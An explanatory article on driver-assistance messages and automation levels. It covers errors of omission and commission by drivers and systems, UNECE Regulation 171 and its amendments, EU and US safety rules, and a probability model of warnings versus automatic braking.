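# Alerts, recommendations, and errors of omission and commission in driver-assistance interfaces

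## Alerts, recommendations and the two kinds of error

Driver-assistance systems monitor the road around a car, warn the driver and in some cases brake, accelerate or steer, while the driver remains responsible. Forward collision warning sounds a chime or flashes a light when the car approaches an obstacle too fast. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the driver is late to brake. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle in front, and lane keeping steers to hold the car in its lane. When steering and speed control run together under the driver's constant supervision, the car has partial automation, which the engineering association SAE International calls Level 2. The risk engineer Inagaki (2017), in *Automated Driving*, describes the driver's job at this level as supervisory control: the driver watches for objects and events, and intervenes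 when the system falls short. He thinks people are poorly suited to this job because a reliable system seldom fails, which makes monitoring it boring, and when it does fail the driver has to decide at once on incomplete information.

The driver and the system can each make errors of omission, which are failures to act when the situation requires action, and errors of commission, which are wrong actions. How to correct an error depends on who made it and which kind it is. Messages from the car to the driver are one of the main means of correction, but they can also cause new errors.

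### Four messages on one drive

A driver is steering and braking by hand on a motorway when traffic ahead slows sharply, a red symbol flashes and a chime sounds. The driver has to look up, work out what the danger is and choose between braking and steering. If the driver does nothing, a car with automatic emergency braking applies its brakes, but a car that has only forward collision warning keeps going towards the vehicle in front.

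A few minutes later the driver switches on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, and the car settles behind a slow lorry. A proposal to move into the overtaking lane appears on the display. The driver checks the mirrors and either confirms the move or ignores the proposal, in which case the car stays behind the lorry. Then the driver lets go of the wheel for too long, and a message appears with the instruction to hold it. The driver must do so straight away. Otherwise the message usually becomes louder or more insistent, and then the assistance may switch off or the car may slow down, depending on the design. Near the exit the display shows that the car will move into the exit lane in a few seconds unless the driver cancels, so the driver has to check that the lane is free.

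The flashing symbol is an *alert*, a message that draws attention to a hazard or a system state and leaves the choice of action to the driver. The proposed lane change is a *recommendation*, which names a specific action that the driver may accept or refuse. The hands-on message is a *request*, which tells the driver to do something now, such as look at the road or take control. The message before the exit is a *notice of a manoeuvre*, which announces what the car will do unless the driver stops it.

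Manufacturers and researchers use "warning", "alert" and "advisory" loosely, often for the same message. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011), a "warning" can tell the driver to carry out a missing action at once, which makes it a request. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) studied what it called an alarm system in a simulated quality-control task, but the system's cues, "Sort out" and "Pass", are recommendations. Its findings about "alarms" may therefore not apply to a chime that only alerts the driver to a hazard.

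Many real messages also mix the types. A collision display that flashes the word "brake" signals both a hazard and an action to take. Inagaki's 2011 chapter describes an emergency system that first tightens the seat belt and sounds a warning urging the driver to brake, then brakes automatically if it calculates that the driver is responding too late. For a driver who knows this sequence, the warning is in effect also a notice that the car may brake automatically.

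### Stages and levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over from a person into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A camera view of the blind spot automates only the first stage. A collision alert automates the first two, because the system detects the vehicle ahead and computes that the gap is closing too fast. The driver still chooses and acts. Recommendations and requests also automate the choice of action, but the design makes no provision for the driver to decline a request. When the system gives notice of a manoeuvre, it performs all four stages, though the driver can still stop the last one.

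The engineer Thomas Sheridan's scale of automation divides choosing and carrying out an action more finely, into ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 2 it offers a full set of options. At level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 the computer executes its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer executes it. At level 7 the computer acts and then always informs the human; at level 8 it informs the human only on request, and at level 9 only if its own program calls for it. Level 10 leaves the human out altogether. Inagaki and two colleagues later inserted a level 6.5, at which the computer announces an action and then carries it out without allowing time for a veto.

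An alert alone is at level 1 on this scale, since it offers no action. A recommendation is at level 4, or level 5 if the car can carry it out once the driver confirms. A notice of a manoeuvre is at level 6. Requests are hard to place because the scale grades what the computer does, while a request concerns what the human must do.

Levels 5 and 6 have much the same effect on an attentive driver, who can get the lane change if they want it and prevent it if they object. If the driver does not respond, the car stays in its lane at level 5 but changes lanes at level 6. At level 6, a lack of response therefore counts as agreement, even when the driver has missed the message or not understood it.

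Inagaki's 2017 lecture applies the same distinction to requests to take back control. His cases concern Level 3 automation, in which the car does all the driving under set conditions and the human only has to be ready to take over. In the baseline design, the system asks the driver to resume control within ten seconds and disengages when the time is up. If the driver has not responded, nobody is then controlling the car. The level 5 version keeps the system running until it has confirmed that the driver is back in control. If the driver does not respond, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop, in which a crash is less likely. The level 6 version lets the driver veto the handover, and a veto also leads to a minimal risk condition. If the driver does not respond at all, however, the system disengages as in the baseline, leaving nobody in control. At level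 6.5, the system announces that it is about to deactivate and then does so immediately.

Inagaki ranks the approval design as the least risky, followed by the veto design, the baseline and then the level 6.5 announcement. The ranking comes from reasoning through the outcomes, and that reasoning is hard to fault. A veto helps a driver who is awake and knows that he or she is not ready, but it doesn't help a driver who has fallen asleep, who is in the most danger from a handover.

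### Whose omission, whose commission

Writers on automation use "omission" and "commission" in three senses. In a 2011 chapter, Inagaki applies the words to the driver's behaviour. He sorts control actions into those the situation needs, those it allows and those it rules out. A *driver omission* is a needed action that the driver fails to select or carry out, and a *driver commission* is an inappropriate action that the driver selects and carries out. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, give a standard example of each: a distracted driver who does not brake when the vehicle ahead decelerates rapidly, and a driver who is about to steer into the next lane without having noticed a faster vehicle coming up from behind.

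Inagaki and Sheridan also connect the two errors to different gaps in the driver's awareness. A driver who has not perceived something critical may not notice the need to act. One who has perceived it but misjudged what it means may choose an unsuitable action, and one who fails to foresee what happens next may take the right action too late. Even a fully aware driver may fail if there is too little time to act, and Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that it is wise to blame the driver in such a case.

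If a driver fails to brake (an omission), a message can prompt the driver to brake, or the system can brake itself. If a driver starts an unsafe lane change (a commission), a message can tell the driver to break it off, or the system can work against the steering. An *override* is any braking, accelerating or steering by the driver that takes priority over the system's action. *Hard protection* blocks the driver's input and cannot be overridden. *Soft protection* resists the input, for instance by making the steering wheel stiffer than usual, but a driver who is sure of the move can still push through.

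The second sense comes from research on *automation bias*, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea with colleagues in studies of pilots and other users of automated aids. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring software, quotes a definition in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid has not detected it, and commission errors, in which a person wrongly follows what the aid directs or announces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both errors from aviation and monitoring tasks with conventional automation, and adds that the strength of the bias appears to vary with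 the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

These induced errors are still driver errors, and they look the same as any others from outside. A driver who does not brake may have been daydreaming, or may have been waiting for an alert that never came. A collision alert can rouse the daydreamer, but it cannot help the driver who was waiting for it, because the system missed the hazard. That driver can be helped only by looking at the road or by a second system with different sensors.

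In the third sense, the system itself errs. A *system omission* occurs when the system fails to warn, brake or steer when it should, and a *system commission* occurs when it warns, advises, brakes or steers when it should not, or does so in the wrong way. Research on warnings usually calls these errors misses and false alarms. The driving study *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, for example, counts a hazard without a cue as a miss and a cue without a hazard as a false alarm. The broader terms are more useful for automation that steers and brakes, since a car can also brake too weakly or steer towards the wrong lane.

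| Error | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Driver omission | The vehicle ahead brakes hard and a distracted driver does not react | The system prompts the driver to brake, or brakes in the driver's place |
| Driver commission | The driver starts a lane change in front of a faster vehicle | The system tells the driver to stop the manoeuvre, or resists or blocks the steering |
| Driver omission induced by an aid | The collision warning misses a stopped car, and a driver who was counting on the chime does not brake | The driver checks the road and brakes, or a separate system intervenes |
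| Driver commission induced by an aid | A false collision alert sounds on a clear road and the driver brakes hard | The driver checks the road and releases the brake |
| System omission | Cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle | The driver supplies the missing braking |
| System commission | The car brakes for no reason, or steers towards the next lane | The driver cancels the action or counteracts it with the accelerator or the steering wheel |

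One event can belong in several rows of the table. If cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle and the supervising driver does not brake either, there is both a system omission and a driver omission, and the driver may well have failed to brake because they trusted the system. Automatic braking can rescue a distracted driver, but it is a system commission when the sensors have mistaken a harmless object for a hazard.

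The two system errors are sometimes hard to tell apart. In a case from Inagaki's lecture, a car's steering assistance lost track of the lane markings at an intersection and the car entered the oncoming lane. This was an omission if the assistance merely stopped steering, and a commission if it steered the car across. The driver has to bring the car back in either case, but after a commission the driver may also have to work against the system's steering. A system omission or commission with no message to the driver is a *silent failure*, which the driver can discover only by watching the road and the car's behaviour.

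### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished two ways of responding to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting on a message when it appears, and *reliance* is taking the absence of a message to mean that no action is needed. A driver who brakes at every chime shows high compliance, while one who never checks the blind spot when its warning light is off shows high reliance. The same person may do one without the other. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested how independent the two are.

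Compliance and reliance make the system useful when it is right, but can lead to errors when it is wrong. Compliance leads to an induced commission when the message is false, as when a driver brakes hard for a hazard that is not there. Reliance leads to an induced omission when the system misses a hazard and the driver takes its silence to mean there is none. Too little compliance is also harmful, because a driver who has learned to ignore the chime will ignore it even when it is right, and so commit an ordinary driver omission.

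Wiczorek and Meyer turned the two ideas into quantities with the help of signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory assigns each person a criterion *c*, the amount of evidence the person wants before declaring that a signal is present:

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real signals that the person reports, the false-alarm rate is the share of non-signals that the person wrongly reports, and *z* converts each proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A high *c* means a cautious person who seldom reports a signal. The researchers measured *c* first without the aid and then separately for trials with a red cue (signal) and a green cue (no signal):

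compliance = *c* without aid − *c* with red cue

reliance = *c* with green cue − *c* without aid

Compliance is how much a red cue lowers the evidence a person demands before acting, and reliance is how much a green cue raises it. A collision warning system usually has no green cue. It is silent both when it correctly detects no hazard and when it misses one, so the driver can't tell from the silence which has happened.

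On Meyer's analysis, a rational person would base compliance on how often a message proves true and reliance on how often silence proves safe. On the road these two figures can differ greatly because dangerous situations are rare. Suppose that one situation in a thousand is dangerous, and that a system gives an alert in 99% of the dangerous situations and 1% of the safe ones. Then only about one alert in eleven is true, while silence is wrong about once in 100,000 times. A driver with such a system has good reason to doubt each alert and even better reason to trust silence. Because misses are so rare, the driver will have had almost no practice at catching one when it happens.

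Inagaki's 2011 chapter distinguishes *overtrust*, the mistaken conclusion that a system is trustworthy, from *overreliance*, the decision to depend on the system because of that conclusion. He argues that the risk differs between systems. Drivers see adaptive cruise control at work every day, so they easily come to trust it, and they can then trust it wrongly in a new traffic situation that differs slightly from a familiar one. Relying on it also lets them relax or attend to the route. Emergency braking hardly ever operates, so few drivers see enough of it to understand accurately what it does. When it does operate, it finishes within seconds, which leaves drivers no time to enjoy any benefit from relying on it and almost no time to correct a mistake.

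Inagaki concludes that drivers are unlikely to over-rely on emergency braking. He was responding to Japanese regulators, whose fear of driver inattention led to the systems of that time being designed to soften collisions instead of avoiding them. His argument is convincing for the few seconds when the brakes are working. It is less convincing for the minutes before, when a driver may look at a phone for longer because the system is ready to brake, which is the kind of inattention the regulators feared.

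## What regulations require the car to tell the driver

Worry about inattentive drivers has since led to detailed rules on what a partly automated car must tell its driver, and how soon. The fullest set is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024. UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on technical rules for approving new vehicle types. Sixty-one contracting parties apply Regulation 171, according to the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs.

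The regulation covers "driver control assistance systems", its name for partial automation. Its introduction gives the reason for most of the rules on messages: the better a system works, the more a driver tends to trust it and the less closely they tend to supervise it, and they may even mistake the car for a self-driving one. A car with the system must also have automatic emergency braking, and either a warning or a steering correction for drifting out of the lane. The partial automation must not suppress the emergency braking, so the brakes may still come on for a hazard that both the driver and the partial automation have missed.

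### Who starts a manoeuvre

Under the regulation, a manoeuvre is a move that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, such as a lane change or a turn. In a *driver-initiated* manoeuvre, the driver commands the move without a prior request from the car. In a *driver-confirmed* manoeuvre, the car proposes the move on a display and starts it only after the driver confirms. In a *system-initiated* manoeuvre, the car gives notice and then starts the move itself. It must give this notice at least three seconds ahead "where possible", and at 130 km/h it travels about 108 metres in that time.

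Driver-confirmed manoeuvres match level 5 on Sheridan's scale and do not proceed without the driver's approval, while system-initiated manoeuvres match level 6 and proceed if the driver does not respond. If a driver watching the lorry in front misses the notice of a system-initiated lane change, the car pulls out without anyone having checked for a motorcycle that its sensors might have missed.

A manoeuvre may not start while the car detects that the driver is disengaged or that there is a risk of collision on its path. These conditions cover a driver who is looking at a phone, but not an attentive driver who has missed the notice. The original text requires only a visual notice, and the system that monitors the driver's eyes does not count the instrument panel as a place the driver needs to look. A driver who watches the road, as the monitoring encourages, can easily miss a silent notice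 on the panel.

UNECE also restricts which manoeuvres the car may propose for the driver to confirm. The car must have a justifiable reason for the manoeuvre, and may not knowingly propose one that would force other road users to brake unreasonably. Even after the driver confirms, the car must check that the path is clear, that the reason still exists and that the target lane is within the system's limits. These checks can catch a driver's error of commission, such as confirming a lane change without looking in the mirror.

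The rule for traffic approaching from behind can be written as a formula. When the car starts to cross the lane marking, the gap to an approaching vehicle must be at least

gap = *dA* + *d*²/6 + *v* × 1 s

where *v* is the car's own speed in metres per second and *d* is how much faster the other vehicle is travelling. The first term is the distance the other vehicle closes before it starts to brake. The delay *A* is 0.4 seconds if the car, while moving sideways towards the marking, detected the full width of that vehicle for at least a second, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. The second term is what it closes while braking at 3 m/s², and the last is the distance the car itself covers in one second, which must remain between them. For a car that pulls out at 80 km/h in front of another doing 130 km/h, the gap comes to about 60 metres with the shorter delay and 74 metres with the longer one.

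If the sensors detect nobody behind, the car must still assume that a vehicle is coming from just beyond their range, at the highest permitted speed or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. A car whose sensors reach only 50 metres back would not be allowed to make the lane change in this example, even on an empty road. The designer may not treat the absence of a detection as proof that the lane is free, which is what a driver does when relying on a blind-spot light.

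### When the driver looks away or lets go

The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and it responds to disengagement with three messages. A *hands-on request* tells the driver to hold the wheel and may at first be only visual. An *eyes-on request* tells the driver to look at the road, and it needs a sound or vibration in addition to the visual message unless the car can confirm that the driver has seen it. A *direct control alert* tells the driver to take over the steering, or both steering and speed, immediately and without assistance. Although it is called an alert, it is a request because it leaves the driver no choice of action.

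The car must give each message by a set deadline. The table shows when each message comes if the driver looks away at 130 km/h and never looks back, and the car waits as long as the original text allows.

| Time since the driver looked away | Latest permitted response | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Eyes-on request | 181 m |
| 8 s | Stronger eyes-on request, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
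| 13 s | Direct control alert | 469 m |
| 18 s | The car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 650 m |

The last limit runs from the first escalated message, at 8 seconds, not from the direct control alert. The 650 metres do not include the stop itself. Manufacturers may act sooner, skip stages or give several messages together.

A driver who lets go of the wheel but keeps watching the road has longer to respond. The hands-on request is due after 5 seconds, but the car may delay it by up to 5 more while it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. The car must strengthen the request within another 10 seconds and start the stopping response within 10 more. The stopping response must therefore start within 30 seconds of the driver letting go, during which a car at 130 km/h travels nearly 1.1 kilometres. The text sets no deadline for a direct control alert in this case.

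These deadlines depend on the driver's behaviour, not on what lies ahead. If a driver travelling at 130 km/h looks down when a stationary vehicle is 200 metres away, the car reaches it after about five and a half seconds, half a second after the first request has to appear. Only a collision alert, automatic braking or the driver happening to look up could help in that case. Experiments have to establish how well drivers regain control after a request.

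A driver may count as looking at the road again after as little as 200 milliseconds. UNECE leaves the manufacturer to decide how to handle a driver who alternates between a phone and brief looks ahead, for example by requiring a longer look or giving the eyes-on request immediately. If the car starts the stopping response more than once, the manufacturer must have a way to keep the system off for the rest of the drive.

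UNECE acknowledges that the monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged. Whatever the time limit, a driver who looks ahead while thinking about something else may get no message, which is an omission by the monitoring system.

### Overrides and limits the car cannot detect

The driver can override partial automation at any time. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the driver's braking takes priority, and speed assistance stays off until the driver takes a separate step to resume it. The driver can also override the system by accelerating harder than it does, but the system then resumes by itself afterwards. Overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

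These limits allow soft protection of the steering but not hard protection. The driver can always overpower partial automation if it steers towards the wrong lane, but this also means the system can't physically prevent the driver from steering into danger. It can only send a message or offer light resistance. Separate rules govern emergency systems that may do more.

The car has to tell the driver about the system's limits only when it can detect them. A *system boundary* is a condition within which the manufacturer designed the system to work, such as a range of speeds or a type of road. When the car detects that it is approaching a boundary, it must tell the driver with enough lead time. When it detects that it has crossed one, it must notify the driver at once and withdraw the assistance in a controllable way. If a front tyre begins to cross a lane marking because the steering has reached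 its limits, the car must avoid a sudden loss of steering support and give a visual warning along with a sound or a vibration.

However, the system cannot detect some boundaries, so the car cannot notify the driver when it crosses them. The manufacturer must document these boundaries and satisfy the approval authority that the inability to detect them does not affect safe operation. The driver may learn of them beforehand from the manual or the other free information that the manufacturer must publish, but UNECE acknowledges that it cannot guarantee that drivers will read or understand this material. Even for detectable boundaries, the car only has to "aim to" detect them, a phrase UNECE uses for duties that a system may not always fulfil.

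The yearly figures that manufacturers must report have the same gap. They cover how often a system switched itself off because of a detected failure or a crossed boundary, and how often a driver's lack of response led to a stopping response. They also include crashes that set off safety devices such as airbags or injured someone badly enough to need medical help. They leave out silent failures that the driver corrected in time, so they will underestimate how often drivers have had to intervene.

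### Which version permits what

UNECE specified how a car should announce a system-initiated manoeuvre before settling the conditions under which it could perform one. The original text sets the three-second notice for these manoeuvres, but the paragraphs for their general requirements and for system-initiated lane changes each contain only the word "Reserved".

A first set of amendments, the 01 series, became binding on 26 September 2025. According to the United Nations (2025), no contracting party objected in the six months after notification. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), the series is meant to enable rules for systems that start manoeuvres themselves, skip hands-on requests, or both.

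The World Forum also voted 41 to none to adopt an amendment that removed references to system-initiated manoeuvres. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the references could have been misinterpreted because the task force responsible had not yet proposed approving such manoeuvres. The amendment probably applied only to the original text, since removing the references from the 01 series would seem inconsistent with that series' purpose. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a companion amendment to the 01 series, which introduced the same guidance on exchanging incident information but removed no references. According to its summary, a May 2026 draft supplement to the original text deleted one more mention of the manoeuvres.

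UNECE's working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft of the next version, the 02 series, in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for a vote in June. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reports that the draft would extend system-initiated manoeuvres beyond highways and to periods when the car withholds requests to put hands on the wheel. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a car could overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could have their hands off the wheel on motorways but would need to keep them on it everywhere else, including in cities.

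Drafters were still changing the text on 11 June. GlobalAutoRegs lists revised test conditions, a reference to "highway-like" roads and a date of 1 September 2029 for no longer accepting type approvals, presumably those granted under earlier versions. The latest identifiable wording is therefore the April draft with these June changes.

Accounts of the June session do not make clear whether the 02 series was adopted. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum adopted amendments to roughly 90 UN regulations, but does not list them. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) covers a different set of rules, adopted on 24 June for fully autonomous vehicles and due to take effect in January 2027. Those rules do not govern cars with a supervising driver, and their adoption does not show that the 02 series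 passed. If it did pass, it would also take effect around January 2027, after a six-month objection period. Until its adoption is confirmed, it is safer to treat the 02 series as a draft.

A further change, due for a vote in November 2026, is a supplement to the 01 series that the working party approved in May. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, it would let cars withhold hands-on requests on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. Such a road, in the definition GlobalAutoRegs gives, has at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h and a physical barrier between directions, with no level crossings, pedestrian crossings or junctions at road level. Without hands-on requests, the car has to rely mainly on monitoring the driver's eyes to check that the driver is paying attention.

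### The dispute over system-initiated manoeuvres

ETSC objects that more capable assistance makes drivers less attentive while leaving them legally responsible for everything the car does. Like Inagaki, it doubts that people can supervise a machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second. It also argues that the main safeguard, a check that the driver is looking ahead, cannot show that the driver is thinking about the road. UNECE concedes this last point in its introduction to the original text.

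Norway welcomed the stronger driver monitoring in the draft 02 series, but objected that the wider scope for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance systems too close to automated ones. Norway and China also asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. In May, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, Norway asked what safety benefit the idea of a highway-like road would bring, and China said that the idea did not fit its road classification.

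In January, the chair of the task force answered a suspicion that the frequent amendments were fixing dangerous rules by saying that each series adds new uses and is not meant to repair safety defects in the previous one. That did not answer the request for evidence. The chair of the working party then said he expected the regulation to improve safety and would welcome data from any delegation. The case for the change rests on reasons other than such data. The original regulation was meant to fill a gap as manufacturers brought more advanced systems to market, and its text lists greater comfort and a lighter workload for drivers as benefits of the systems. The draft 02 series adds stronger driver monitoring, tests in more complex situations and safety-management duties for manufacturers.

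Those are good reasons to regulate the technology, but weaker reasons to let a car proceed without the driver's consent, since a driver-confirmed lane change offers nearly the same comfort and requires only one button press. A supporter could reply that drivers who are asked often will press the button by reflex, so the press would no longer show much real consent. Neither side gave the working party measurements that would settle this.

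ETSC also wants a European agency to investigate crashes involving these systems, and contrasts the EU with the United States, where manufacturers must report such crashes to a central authority. Under Regulation 171, the reports go to the authority that approved the vehicle type. The World Forum adopted guidance for the 01 series on sharing incident information, which should help these authorities compare cases but is far from a substitute for an independent investigator.

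### Intelligent speed assistance in the EU

The EU's rules on intelligent speed assistance address a driver's error of commission, driving faster than the limit, and let the manufacturer choose how firmly the car responds. The General Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, made the system compulsory for new types of vehicle from July 2022 and for all new vehicles from July 2024. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958 permits four forms. Two begin with a visual signal, and if the driver keeps speeding, one adds a sound and the other a vibration. The third pushes the accelerator pedal back against the driver's foot, and the fourth limits the car's speed.

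The sound and the vibration are alerts. Pedal feedback and speed control are soft protection, because the driver can override them by pressing the pedal harder. The driver must always be able to exceed the system's prompted speed. The driver can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

All four forms satisfy the same legal duty, but their errors have different consequences. If the camera mistakes a 50 km/h sign on a slip road for the motorway limit, a car with the acoustic form sounds a needless chime, while one with speed control starts to slow down in fast traffic until the driver overrides it with the accelerator. When the reading is right and an inattentive driver is speeding, speed control slows the car by itself, whereas the chime works only if the driver responds.

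Regulation 171's speed rules for cars under partial automation apply alongside any regional law. The car must show the speed limit continuously and give a visual signal when the car exceeds it. If the limit drops below the system's set speed, the system must adopt the lower speed and alert the driver with a sound or vibration, which the driver can turn off permanently. The manufacturer may instead let the driver confirm or reject each change first. The manufacturer therefore chooses whether the system needs the driver's confirmation to change speed, whereas UNECE classifies lane changes with and without confirmation as separate kinds of manoeuvre.

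### The US emergency-braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in May 2024, requires new cars and light trucks to give a forward collision warning that the driver can both see and hear, and to brake automatically. The automatic braking must work at up to about 145 km/h when a crash with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and at up to about 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must avoid touching the vehicle ahead. The driver does not brake in some of these tests and brakes too little in others, so the standard covers both a driver omission and a correct response that is too weak.

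The standard also tests for system commissions in two scenarios. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel roadworks plate, which can return a strong radar echo. In the other, it passes between two parked vehicles at the same speed. The automatic braking may not add more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's own braking in either test, so a car that brakes lightly for no reason can still pass.

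NHTSA presented these tests as a baseline, not a guarantee against false braking. Two track tests can expose a crude fault, but they can't measure how often a car brakes wrongly over thousands of kilometres of ordinary traffic, where dangerous situations are rare. The limit also applies only to braking, so a car that sounds a false collision warning over the steel plate still passes if it doesn't brake too hard.

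As issued, the standard gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group of car makers, asked a federal appeals court in January 2025 to overturn it. The group had argued that cars built to avoid all contact at these speeds would brake well before drivers expect, and that vehicles behind would hit them. If that is right, a strict rule against errors of omission by the system could cause more errors of commission. The standard's two false-activation tests are too narrow to rule this out.

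## A probability model of warning and intervening

In 2012 Inagaki and Sheridan published a small probability model that can quantify trade-offs like the one the car makers raised. They asked whether a car should ever act without the driver's instruction. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic seems to forbid this, because it requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that a car sometimes has to act, because drivers don't always respond to warnings and need time when they do. The "warnings" in their model are requests, but the same formulas apply to alerts.

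### A driver who does not brake

Suppose the vehicle ahead slows sharply and the driver does nothing. The system first classifies the traffic as safe or unsafe. If the result is "unsafe", it checks whether the driver is braking. It supports the driver, with either a warning or automatic braking, only if it detects no braking. If the system wrongly classifies the traffic as safe, it never checks the driver.

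The model separates what is true from what the system detects. U and S stand for unsafe and safe traffic, A for a driver who is taking the necessary action, and NA for one who is taking no action. Quotation marks show the system's finding, so P("U" | U) is the probability that the system finds the traffic unsafe when it is unsafe, and P("U" | S) is the probability that the system finds it unsafe when it is safe.

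A warning prevents the crash only if the system detects the danger, detects the driver's inaction, and the driver then responds. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two detections fail independently of each other, so the probabilities multiply:

P(crash prevented by warning) = P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA) × P(driver responds)

P(crash prevented by automatic braking) = P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA)

In an invented example, the system detects 95% of dangers and 98% of cases where the driver fails to act, and drivers respond to 80% of warnings. The warning then prevents 74% of crashes (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.8), and automatic braking prevents 93% (0.95 × 0.98). The formulas differ only in the driver's response, so in this model braking always prevents at least as many crashes as a warning, however poor the sensors are.

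The system can also support a driver who doesn't need it. If the driver is already braking and the system fails to detect this, the support is redundant:

P(redundant support) = P("U" | U) × P("NA" | A)

Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to be rare, since a car's electronics can easily register whether the driver is braking. A redundant warning may confuse or annoy the driver, and redundant braking may make the car slow a little harder than the driver expected.

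The more serious error occurs on a safe road, when the driver is right to do nothing:

P(wrong support) = P("U" | S) × P("NA" | NA)

This probability is the same for a warning and for automatic braking, but the consequences differ. A wrong warning makes the driver trust the system less, while wrong braking may cause the vehicle behind to hit the car.

### A driver who starts an unsafe lane change

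For a lane change, the system takes the two steps in the opposite order. It first looks for signs that the driver intends to change lanes, and checks the traffic in the next lane only if it finds them, because a fast vehicle coming up in that lane is no danger to a driver who stays in the current one.

The system can detect from the brakes that the driver is not braking, but it has to infer an intention to change lanes before the driver acts on it. More frequent glances at the side mirror may signal that intention, but drivers also glance at the mirror just to keep track of traffic. Waiting until the driver turns the wheel can make the inference more certain, but it leaves the driver less time to respond to a warning.

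The turn signal is an imperfect sign that a driver means to leave the lane, because drivers don't always use it. In *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, Grove, Atwood and colleagues (2016) followed 150 US trucks fitted with one of two makes of warning system. Of the lane-departure warnings they sampled, 76% for one make and 65% for the other were advisory, given when drivers left the lane on purpose without signalling.

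If the driver does start an unsafe lane change, the probability of preventing a crash depends on the type of support:

P(crash prevented by warning) = P("A" | A) × P("U" | U) × P(driver gives way to warning)

P(crash prevented by soft protection) = P("A" | A) × P("U" | U) × P(driver gives way to resistance)

P(crash prevented by hard protection) = P("A" | A) × P("U" | U)

The next table again uses invented numbers. The system detects 80% of intended lane changes and 95% of dangers, and drivers comply with 70% of warnings and 85% of soft interventions.

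| Support | Calculation | Share of crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7 | 0.53 |
| Soft protection | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Hard protection | 0.8 × 0.95 | 0.76 |

Even hard protection does little better here than the simple warning did in the braking example, because the system misses a fifth of the drivers' intentions.

If the lane change is safe, the probability of wrong support is P("A" | A) × P("U" | S) for all three types, but only hard protection prevents the driver from making it. Inagaki and Sheridan think these errors are hard to reduce, partly because engineers prefer false alarms to misses and partly because no single setting suits drivers of different skill. In simulator tests, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes.

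The system may also detect an intention that the driver does not have. The probability of unnecessary support is then P("A" | NA) × P("U" | S) if the next lane is safe to enter, and P("A" | NA) × P("U" | U) if it is not. With illustrative values of 2% for the chance of detecting an intention that does not exist and 1% for the chance of judging a safe lane unsafe, these probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.019. Nearly all the unnecessary warnings would therefore come when another vehicle is approaching, about one for every fifty vehicles that overtake.

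Unnecessary protection can be less of a nuisance than an unnecessary warning. A driver who is not turning the wheel can't feel the resistance, so may never notice it unless the car also sounds an alert. However, a driver who suddenly had to swerve around an obstacle would have to steer against it.

### How many alerts are true

These formulas assume we already know whether a situation is dangerous or safe. A driver who hears a chime instead needs to know how likely danger is. That probability depends on the *base rate*, the share of all situations that are dangerous, as in the earlier example where only one alert in eleven was true. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same point about collision warnings.

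Suppose, in the braking example, that 1 in 10,000 moments of driver inaction is dangerous and that the system misjudges a safe moment 1 time in 1,000. Ten million moments of inaction then produce the following alerts:

| | Dangerous moments | Safe moments |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Alerts | 931 | 9,799 |

Only 931 of the 10,730 alerts, or about 9%, are true. With *p* as the base rate, the general formula is

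P(danger | alert) = *p* × P("U" | U) / [*p* × P("U" | U) + (1 − *p*) × P("U" | S)]

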